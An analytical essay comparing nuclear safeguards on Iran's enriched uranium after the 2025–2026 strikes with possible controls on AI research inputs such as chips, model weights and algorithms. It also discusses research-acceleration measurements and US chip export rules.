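Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its staff for their safety.

The IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the uranium enriched to 60% survived the destruction of the plants, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Much of it was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance, but images cannot show what the vehicles were carrying.

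The inspectors had lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record from seals and cameras that lets them rely on an old measurement. When that record breaks, inspectors can use the old figure as a starting point, but they have to find the material and measure it again. Until they do, they cannot tell whether anyone has moved, enriched or hidden any of it.

This would be fairly simple if Iran produced all the containers undamaged, but much harder if it said that some of the uranium lay under rubble or had leaked away in the bombing. At 60% enrichment, one significant quantity is less than 42 kg of uranium, so a 10% uncertainty in the whole stock would be enough to conceal that much. Inspectors had the same problem with the stuck plutonium at Tokai, but in Iran they would be working in bombed tunnels and with a government they did not trust.

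Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections, including at the bombed sites. The same month, the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had suspended came back into force. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

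### A second war

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The first strikes, aimed mainly at military targets, killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

Nuclear sites still suffered some damage. The IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab. An attack also damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025.

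In June 2026 the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But the talks stalled, and inspectors have visited only Bushehr since the second war began. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. That week American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The United States struck Iran again in early November, according to Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026).

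The IAEA's statute required the board to report Iran to the UN Security Council once it had found non-compliance, but the board waited 15 months. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, says the delay was meant to give Iran more chances to cooperate. The referral is unlikely to change much because Russia and China can veto any new measure, though both let the Council act in 2006.

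### The plant at Isfahan

In its next report, on 13 November, the IAEA singled out the enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the first attacks. The IAEA admitted that it does not know the plant's "exact location" or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. Iran has told the IAEA only that the plant was attacked. The IAEA had offered to start by examining the plant's design at an office in Tehran, but Iran has not allowed even that.

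If Iran had still been applying modified Code 3.1, it would have had to hand over the design when it decided to build the plant, and inspectors might have visited before the war. Inspectors know of a fourth enrichment plant but have no access to it. They cannot estimate how many centrifuges Iran might have put there, because they have not seen the centrifuge workshops since 2021. FDD points out that there is no public evidence of renewed enrichment at the plants Iran had declared earlier. This offers some reassurance about Natanz and Fordow, but very little about the fourth plant, because inspectors do not know where it is.

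### Why Iran refuses inspections

Iran has given several reasons for keeping inspectors out. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said in September that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". In November Iran added that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was publicly threatening further attacks. It also fears that information from inspections would reach the United States, which sits on the IAEA's board and has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

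Iran also wants the IAEA to condemn the strikes. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that inspectors could not return until the agency had done so, according to *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026). Grossi told the board on the day of the first attack that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, but Iran does not regard this as enough. Najafi argues that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring confuses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

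At the November board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from reaching the sites. The IAEA holds that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

Iran's fear of leaks is understandable for the hidden uranium, because an attacker would most want to know exactly where it is. But Israel and the United States had their own intelligence, and nobody has publicly shown that inspectors' data guided the bombing. The fear is also a weaker reason for withholding information about places that hold no HEU. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 strikes did not damage, and Iran has given no information on these either since the second war began, except for Bushehr. President Masoud Pezeshkian has said that Iran would accept verification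 as part of a wider agreement, which suggests that Iran is also withholding access to gain leverage in negotiations.

### An accurate alarm, or a failed system?

Defenders of safeguards, which Acton compares to a burglar alarm, can point out that governments had more than twenty years of warning. Inspectors exposed Iran's false statements in 2003. They reported each step beyond the 2015 limits, and on the day the bombing started they could account for Iran's most dangerous material almost to the kilogram. Iran enriched uranium to 60% openly, and the IAEA never reported catching it diverting declared uranium to a weapon.

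They argue that diplomacy failed even though measurement worked, and the 2015 agreement is their best evidence. Under its strict limits and close monitoring, Iran was about a year from having enough HEU for a bomb. Iran came within days of that amount only after an American president had abandoned the agreement for reasons that had little to do with inspectors' findings.

The opposing case is that a warning has little value if no effective response follows. For years inspectors recorded the growth of a stockpile that had no convincing civilian use, but the rules they were enforcing allowed it. Iran could restrict access whenever it wanted leverage. An opposition group made the existence of Natanz public, and Western governments did the same for Fordow. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance one day before the war, too late for the Security Council to act. The military response then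 destroyed the monitoring, so after June 2025 the IAEA could no longer say how much uranium enriched to 60% Iran had.

Supporters of the strikes would add that, by wrecking the three plants, force achieved what two decades of reports had not. The Arms Control Association, which calls the attacks illegal, accepts in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* that they set the programme back, but argues that they cannot remove Iran's ability to build a bomb. The unaccounted-for uranium supports that view. Bombs can destroy a large plant, but 440 kg of uranium can be moved by lorry, and Iran needs far less capacity to finish enriching it than it needed to start.

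The defenders' account is the better one for declared material up to June 2025, but not for Iran's centrifuges, which inspectors had lost the ability to count four years earlier. The critics are right that safeguards had no means of enforcing compliance when inspectors found a problem. In North Korea, too, the IAEA detected a false declaration long before the first nuclear test, and governments could not agree on a response that worked. With Iran, governments did have a response that worked for a while, when Iran accepted limits in return for sanctions relief.

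It is impossible to say whether the strikes gained more time than that agreement did. Iran has probably lost most of the centrifuges it was running, which should have lengthened its breakout time. But calculating that time requires knowing how much enriched uranium Iran has and how many centrifuges could enrich it further, and the IAEA can no longer supply either number.

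## Inputs to automated AI research tested against the nuclear properties

To calculate Iran's breakout time, analysts need to know how much enriched uranium it has and how many centrifuges it can run. Nobody has agreed on equivalent quantities for automated AI research. The candidates are chips, model weights, algorithms, researchers and data. Chips come closest to fissile material because they are hard to make, inspectors could count them, and AI research requires them. But the computing needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling, and inspectors can't tell what a chip is working on by looking at it.

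### What the research uses

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and produces a file that anyone with enough chips can run. Algorithms are the methods for building and training models. Data are the text, images and practice problems that models learn from. Researchers decide what to try, and AI models do more and more of that work, running on the same kinds of chips as the experiments.

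A round of research at an AI company might start with an idea for a better training method. A researcher, human or AI, trains a small model to test it. If the idea works, the company tries it at larger scale and eventually uses it in its next model. Each stage takes compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI that helps to build better AI, treats three uses of compute as separate possible bottlenecks: inference compute for running AI researchers, experimental compute for testing ideas, and training compute for building the next model. A shortage of human labour is another possible bottleneck.

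The table compares the five inputs with fissile material on five of the seven properties of a good chokepoint. The other two, few suppliers and separability, matter most for export controls and inspections.

| Input | Indispensable | Hard to make | Countable | Detectable | Stable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | yes | yes | yes, within measurement error | yes, if inspectors can get close | yes |
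| Chips | yes, but the amount needed varies | yes | yes | large sites are, their use is not | no |
| Model weights | yes, but a published model may do | the first copy only | no | hardly | no |
| Algorithms | yes | hard to discover, easy to pass on | no | hardly | no |
| Human researchers | for now | yes | yes, but the number means less each year | partly | no |
| Data | yes | varies widely | poorly | hardly | no |

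### Can skill replace experiments?

No amount of skill will make a nuclear weapon without fissile material. AI research needs chips just as strictly, because training and running a model are both computations. People disagree about how many it needs. A government cap on the number of chips a company could use might slow it only for a while if better researchers could make the same progress with fewer experiments. But if every promising idea still needed a test that used many chips, the cap would hold back progress however many AI researchers the company had.

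Economists would ask whether research labour and compute are substitutes or complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the progress of algorithms with this equation:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of existing algorithms, K is research compute and L is research labour. The exponent φ is above 1 if proportional improvements get easier to find as algorithms improve, and below 1 if they get harder. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and θ is a scaling constant. F combines compute and labour into research effort, and its most important feature is the elasticity of substitution, σ. Labour can readily replace compute if σ is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

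The effect of adding research labour depends heavily on σ. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight in F, compute stays fixed, and AI increases research labour a hundredfold. If σ is 2.58, research effort rises about 35-fold. If σ is 0.5, it rises just under twofold, and no amount of extra labour would double it. If σ is zero, it does not rise.

The value of σ also determines whether AI research could become self-sustaining on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates without limit when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, φ alone has to exceed 1, which they consider fairly implausible because human researchers could then have caused the same acceleration without AI.

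Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. A simple model of that response gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But the leading models also grew, so experiments at close to their scale became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

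Neither estimate is secure, because there are only 27 observations and many of the inputs are themselves estimates. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses raw compute. If that were the right measure, accounting for the size of the companies' training runs should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. The data also come almost entirely from before AI systems did much research.

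Later theoretical work has not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that a shortage of experimental compute could hold back progress but leaves that possibility out of its model. Its results therefore do not cover the case in which limiting chips would work best.

### What TasteVal measured

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark of experimental research taste, meaning how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results. It has eight tasks drawn from AI research, such as selecting training data or adapting an existing model. The model under test only proposes experiments. A separate AI coding agent, the same one for every participant, runs them on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Twenty-four human experts worked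 under the same rules, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt set the standard.

The main result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

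So better judgement saves compute, at least on these tasks, and the saving is growing fast. The participants in TasteVal ran one experiment at a time on one chip, so a multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same hardware. That does not show that a company could manage with half its chips. The tasks were also much smaller than the experiments at leading companies, and quick to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by about half, although four tasks were too few for the drop to be statistically significant.

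The tasks also came with the problem already chosen. In TASTE, a separate Anthropic benchmark, models pick the better of two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model in the original test, in August 2026, agreed 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the final submissions from TasteVal's models, and it found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the lack of new ideas may reflect what anyone can do with 40 hours on one chip. Still, the results are evidence about skilled tuning and recombination, so it is unclear whether the rapid doubling would continue if further progress required new ideas. The quality of the final results, regardless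 of the compute used, has doubled only about every 15 months and shows no acceleration.

When AI does the labour, substituting labour for experiments mostly means using chips differently. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers is proportional to the inference compute available to run them. Jaffe and Sherburn found tentative evidence of this trade-off when they made one model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments. Its estimated efficiency with experimental compute rose by 38%, while the total cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency gain was wide enough to include zero.

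This is why chips pass the test of indispensability even if σ is high. Companies' spending also suggests that chips are hard to replace. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. Some of that pays for serving customers, so it does not measure what research requires. But a company that could easily replace chips with ingenuity would have less reason to keep buying so many.

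A nuclear programme has much less room for such savings, because a bomb physically requires a minimum amount of material. Nobody knows what the equivalent minimum is for AI research, or whether current methods are close to it.

### Making an input and copying it

Advanced chips are among the hardest goods to manufacture, and only a few companies can produce them. That barrier is still high in late 2026, but it may weaken as others learn to make the chips, as the barrier to uranium enrichment did when centrifuges spread.

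Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of compute, but copying the finished weights exactly takes almost no effort. An enrichment plant, by contrast, has to do as much work for its second 25 kg of uranium-235 as for its first. Stealing uranium also leaves the owner with less of it, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place, so accounts like those the IAEA keeps for plutonium would not reveal the theft of weights.

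Many developers also publish their weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI reported in a 2025 review that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models. Larger open-weight models are closer, and the best of them trail by some months as of December 2026. Controlling the weights of the most advanced models could therefore protect a lead of months, and only until someone publishes a model of similar ability, since nobody can recall the copies after that.

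A country that obtains the weights of a capable model still needs chips to run it, and needs a great many to run thousands of copies as researchers and test their ideas. As weights spread, the number of chips a country has becomes more important to anyone who wants to control research, because it then does much to determine how much research the country can do with a model.

Algorithms raise the problem that the American consultants of 1946 saw in nuclear knowledge. A new training method may take years to find, but a competent specialist can learn it from a few pages. Secrecy can slow its spread, and AI companies keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons. Some of the skill needed to use these methods is tacit, as it was with centrifuges. But inspectors cannot account for a method by weighing it, as they can with fissile material, or confirm that someone no longer knows it.

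Human researchers are scarce and take years to train, and a government can count them more easily than it can count ideas. But the number of researchers is becoming a poor guide to how much research a company can do. In TasteVal, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chip time, while an attempt by a human expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary. If AI systems take over the tasks that still need people, the size of the research workforce will depend on how many copies of those systems the available chips can run.

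Data vary more than the other inputs. Developers can collect large amounts of text from the public internet, while problems written and checked by experts are expensive. Once either kind exists, it is as easy to copy as model weights. Controls on data might slow a developer that needed an unusual dataset, but no single dataset is necessary for all AI research.

### Counting chips

Chips can be counted one by one, like fuel assemblies in a storage pond, so counting them avoids the measurement errors expected at Rokkasho. If a company declared 100,000 chips and 1,000 were missing or fake, inspectors who checked about 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000, by the IAEA's sampling formula.

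Outsiders can also estimate how many chips are entering use. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps to make Google's AI chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power equal to 2 million H100s. The number shipped rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. An inventory would therefore have to record the type of each chip as well as the total, whereas one gram of uranium-235 is equivalent to any other.

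The more serious weakness is that chips have no equivalent of a material balance, which can show that an enrichment plant has made more HEU than its owner declared. Computing does not change a chip, so one could spend six months on forbidden research and still be in its rack, with its serial number intact, when inspectors came. By counting chips, inspectors can work out the most research a company could have done, but not how much it did.

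### What outsiders can see

The largest data centres are easier to find than a centrifuge plant. Kemp thought that one diesel generator could power enough centrifuges for a bomb a year. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI estimated in September that SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. That is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site this large needs big buildings, cooling equipment and a power supply, all of which are hard to hide.

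Analysts can estimate capacity in China too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Such estimates should be good enough to show who could carry out automated research on the largest scale. Analysts would miss small projects, since a TasteVal attempt needs only one chip for 40 hours, but a small project cannot run thousands of AI researchers.

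Power consumption does not show whether the chips in a building are answering customers' questions or running experiments, and they can switch between the two within a day. Research also leaves no physical trace outside the computers comparable to the particles that inspectors collect at enrichment plants. Even the ratio of research to training compute that Whitfill and Wu used came from a news report about OpenAI's spending.

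Released models are also an imperfect clue to a company's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is hard to defend once the company's unreleased models are included. An outsider might therefore learn of an acceleration only after the company had been using the models responsible for it.

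### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best public measurement of automated research so far required Anthropic's cooperation. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic gave METR data on training methods, compute, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, and METR interviewed about 15 employees.

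*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

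The finding about training compute is a problem for anyone relying on chips as a chokepoint, because an inspector who tracked only the growth of Anthropic's training runs would have missed most of the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. This is evidence that a shortage of experimental compute is not about to halt the acceleration, but it does not mean compute is unimportant, since Anthropic was adding chips throughout.

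Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks, which would be directly relevant to how well a limit on chips might work.

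Anthropic's reason is plausible, and any inspection system would face the same difficulty. Rivals may learn to speed up their own research from evidence of how a company is doing it, so publishing that evidence could spread one of the inputs that the inspectors were meant to control. An agency could keep the evidence confidential, as the IAEA does with much of what it learns. Outsiders would then have to trust the agency's judgement, as they still have to trust Livermore's verdict on the Nth Country Experiment.

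Access also changed METR's view of Anthropic's reporting. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But after seeing the private version of the Risk Report and other internal data, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

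Surveying staff is a poor substitute for such data. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, and judged that a survey of employees' use of AI provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

The nearest nuclear precedent is South Africa, where inspectors reconstructed fifteen years of production with help from the people who had run the plant. They could compare the result with a stock of metal they had weighed. METR also had willing hosts, but it had no physical stock to compare its result with, and its range of 1.1 to 2.9 spans almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

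### A threshold that keeps falling

The IAEA has been able to keep the same significant quantities for decades, but a limit on AI tied to a level of performance would have to change constantly.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

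Suppose a government wants to stop unlicensed groups from doing a large body of work at a certain standard, and that the work costs $1 million today. It could set a spending limit of $1 million. But the same work would cost about $77,000 a year later, a thirteenth as much, and about $5,900 the year after that. The limit would have to fall at the same rate to keep preventing the work.

| Measure | At the start | After one year | After two years |
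|---|---|---|---|
| Limit if costs fall 13-fold a year | $1,000,000 | $77,000 | $5,900 |
| Limit if costs fall 4.7-fold a year | $1,000,000 | $210,000 | $45,000 |
| Uranium-235 in a significant quantity of HEU | 25 kg | 25 kg | 25 kg |

If the significant quantity had shrunk 13-fold a year, the IAEA would have been looking for 1.9 kg after one year and about 150 grams after two. Lowering the limit on AI work each year would be legally simple, but each cut would bring many more people under the rules. A million dollars' worth of computing is probably used by a serious organisation, but after two 13-fold cuts the limit would be about $5,900, which a hobbyist could afford.

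The second row of the table uses a slower rate because the decline in cost is uneven. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls about 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than from a reduction in the computing required.

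Price is also an imperfect proxy for compute because it depends on what computing costs and on the seller's margin, as well as on how much computing the model uses. Roodman and Bye say that the price of AI has fallen six times as fast as the price of compute. If they are comparing exponential rates, compute becomes about 1.5 times cheaper each year, and the remaining fall in the price of AI is about 8.5-fold. Even if all of that came from needing less compute, a limit stated in compute would have to fall to about 1/72 of its starting level over two years, instead of 1/169. Companies that sell at a loss to attract customers would distort the price figures further. Those figures also cover only the cost of running finished models, while a limit on research would have to cover training and experiments as well.

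Other measurements differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. Over two years, a limit based on the first would have to fall to 1/600 of its original level, and a limit based on the second only to about a tenth. A regulator could not write the schedule of reductions into a treaty in advance, and would need an agency that measured the trend and revised the limit several times a year. The consultants of 1946 wanted their Atomic Development Authority to redraw its line between safe and dangerous activities in much the same way, but did not expect it to do so that often.

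A limit on the largest stocks of chips would stay useful for longer. Efficiency gains in AI help everyone, including the leading companies, so a developer with 10,000 chips could still do much less than one with a million. Such a limit could slow the leaders, but it could not keep everyone else below a fixed level of performance for long.

### The case that AI has no excludable input

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that differences like these make the nuclear model a mistake. Its main claim is that AI has no excludable input, meaning one that some people can keep from others. It describes the nonproliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. Chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium, but the article predicts that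 Chinese companies will catch up with today's leading suppliers in time. Better algorithms can also make up for weaker hardware, and companies have commercial reasons to spread their models widely.

The article adds that AI is useful almost everywhere, so controls would burden far more ordinary activity than controls on uranium do. It also argues that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the value of AI increases gradually with performance. It favors having standards bodies and sector regulators, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, address each use of AI separately.

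Much of this agrees with the table. Weights, algorithms and data fail as chokepoints mostly because they are easy to copy. But AI Frontiers holds chips to a standard that fissile material has not met either. Uranium ore proved widespread and enrichment plants did not stay exclusive, although AI Frontiers describes nuclear technology as dependent on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials. Nuclear controls have mostly delayed programmes, raised their cost and increased the chance of discovery. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can also delay competitors.

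Supporters of chip controls can therefore reply that chips need only be a partial control point. A limit that reduced the scale of the largest research programmes, or gave other governments a year's notice of them, could be worth having even if some chips escaped it. *Governability-By-Design* (C.K., 2025) adds that the advantage of very large training runs has concentrated the leading models in a few companies, and compares this to the lucky accident that uranium for power stations is easy to distinguish from uranium for bombs. Compute spending has grown greatly since both articles appeared, so the concentration has not yet gone away.

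AI's value grows gradually, which supports this reply more than AI Frontiers acknowledges. An imperfect control is more useful when the danger grows with the amount that gets past it. If 25 kg of uranium-235 gets past a nuclear control system, the system may have failed completely, because one bomb changes a state's position. If a control on AI chips misses 1% of the world's supply, whoever gets those chips can run a small research programme, but the control still restricts the other 99%.

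That advantage would shrink if automated research became self-sustaining. AI Frontiers calls superintelligence an unproven concept but says it might give its creator a lasting lead, which would make AI's value more like that of the bomb. In Whitfill and Wu's model, progress can sustain itself with a fixed stock of chips if labour can replace compute and new ideas do not become too hard to find. A cap on chips alone would then make a developer start later and move more slowly, but would not stop it.

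## Supplier controls and inspections applied to AI chips

A government that wanted to cap the chips available for AI research would need to control who buys them and check who holds them. In the nuclear system, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) sets guidelines for exports and the IAEA carries out inspections. The United States and a few allies already restrict chip exports, but no international body counts or inspects AI chips. Counting them looks feasible, but finding out what they are computing is much harder because the evidence that would reassure a rival government also contains a company's secrets.

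### Who makes the chips

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used ones but does not manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. It prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. Baker notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that four prominent chipmakers (TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC) each reported fewer than 20 modern factories.

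At its narrowest point, this supply chain depends on one company, ASML, whereas fourteen states had significant enrichment plants in 2025. Nobody can yet assemble an ASML machine from parts bought around the world, the way Libya tried to assemble centrifuges. The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power.

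Chips therefore have few suppliers, but only because the engineering is so difficult, and that can change, as it did with the gas centrifuge.

### What the export rules cover

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own controls on the equipment in 2023. The United States also claims legal authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so it can stop TSMC from supplying a Chinese customer.

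These rules did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in foreign data centres and using them over the internet. Nuclear controls have no equivalent gap, because a country cannot make a bomb from uranium that stays abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

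The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, in one data centre or several linked ones. The threshold is the nearest thing in American export law to the IAEA's significant quantity, though officials would have to keep lowering it as research methods improved.

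Suppose a company in Malaysia wants to buy 5,000 H100s for a data centre. Because of the risk of diversion, the rule requires a licence for five countries: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. A company headquartered in the United States would not need one, provided the sale was reported. The seller must also find out who owns the data centre and who its customers are. If the buyer plans to rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese AI developer, the sale needs a licence for that reason too. If the buyer has no such plan but takes on the developer a year later, it must apply then. This remote-access requirement does not apply if the Chinese customer only uses the chips to recommend products to online shoppers.

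The November rule limits supply and requires companies to track computing capacity, but it does not set up an inspectorate. Exporters, chip factories and data centres do most of the checking. The Commerce Department backs this up by threatening import restrictions or stricter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

The rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but which was never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and placed some model weights under export control. Its repeal removes the Commerce Department's export-control category for weights.

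### Smuggling, licensed sales and Chinese production

Smugglers of AI chips appear to route them through third countries, as Khan's network did with centrifuge parts. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* that Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

One suspected case is little evidence of how many chips get through. Nvidia knows what it has sold, but no agency keeps a running account of where the chips are afterwards, so there is no equivalent of nuclear accounting's "material unaccounted for". Chip smuggling also has to be on a much larger scale than HEU smuggling to matter.

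Large numbers of chips have also reached China legally. In January 2026 the United States began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200, a powerful older chip, case by case. The chips went through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, more than a hundred times the new threshold for renting them. In November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

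American policy in 2026 was therefore inconsistent. A government that taxes a sensitive export has a financial reason to allow it. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have had commercial motives too, but they agreed to limit sensitive exports after the sales of reprocessing technology in the 1970s.

Li adds that officials in Beijing were also scrutinising the H200 purchases. China probably does not want to depend on a supplier that can cut it off, and it has companies of its own to protect. Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them, although SMIC has to use older lithography machines. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has a small capacity compared with the largest American one, which suggests that export controls have helped to keep China behind in computing power, though nobody knows how far behind it would be without them.

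Export controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, just as the United States gave Brazil a reason to want its own uranium enrichment when it stopped accepting new fuel orders in 1974. China has far more engineers and money than Brazil had. The controls may prolong the American lead for some years and then lose much of their effect.

### How chip controls differ from the Nuclear Suppliers Group

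| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Chip controls in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | 48 governments, by consensus | the United States, with related rules in a few allied countries |
| China's position | member | main target |
| Stated aim | preventing the spread of nuclear weapons | protecting American security and technological leadership |
| What the buyer must accept | international inspection of all its nuclear activities | checks on its owners and customers, and sometimes a licence |
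| Penalty for breaking the rules | none for a member government | American penalties for companies, and possibly for countries |

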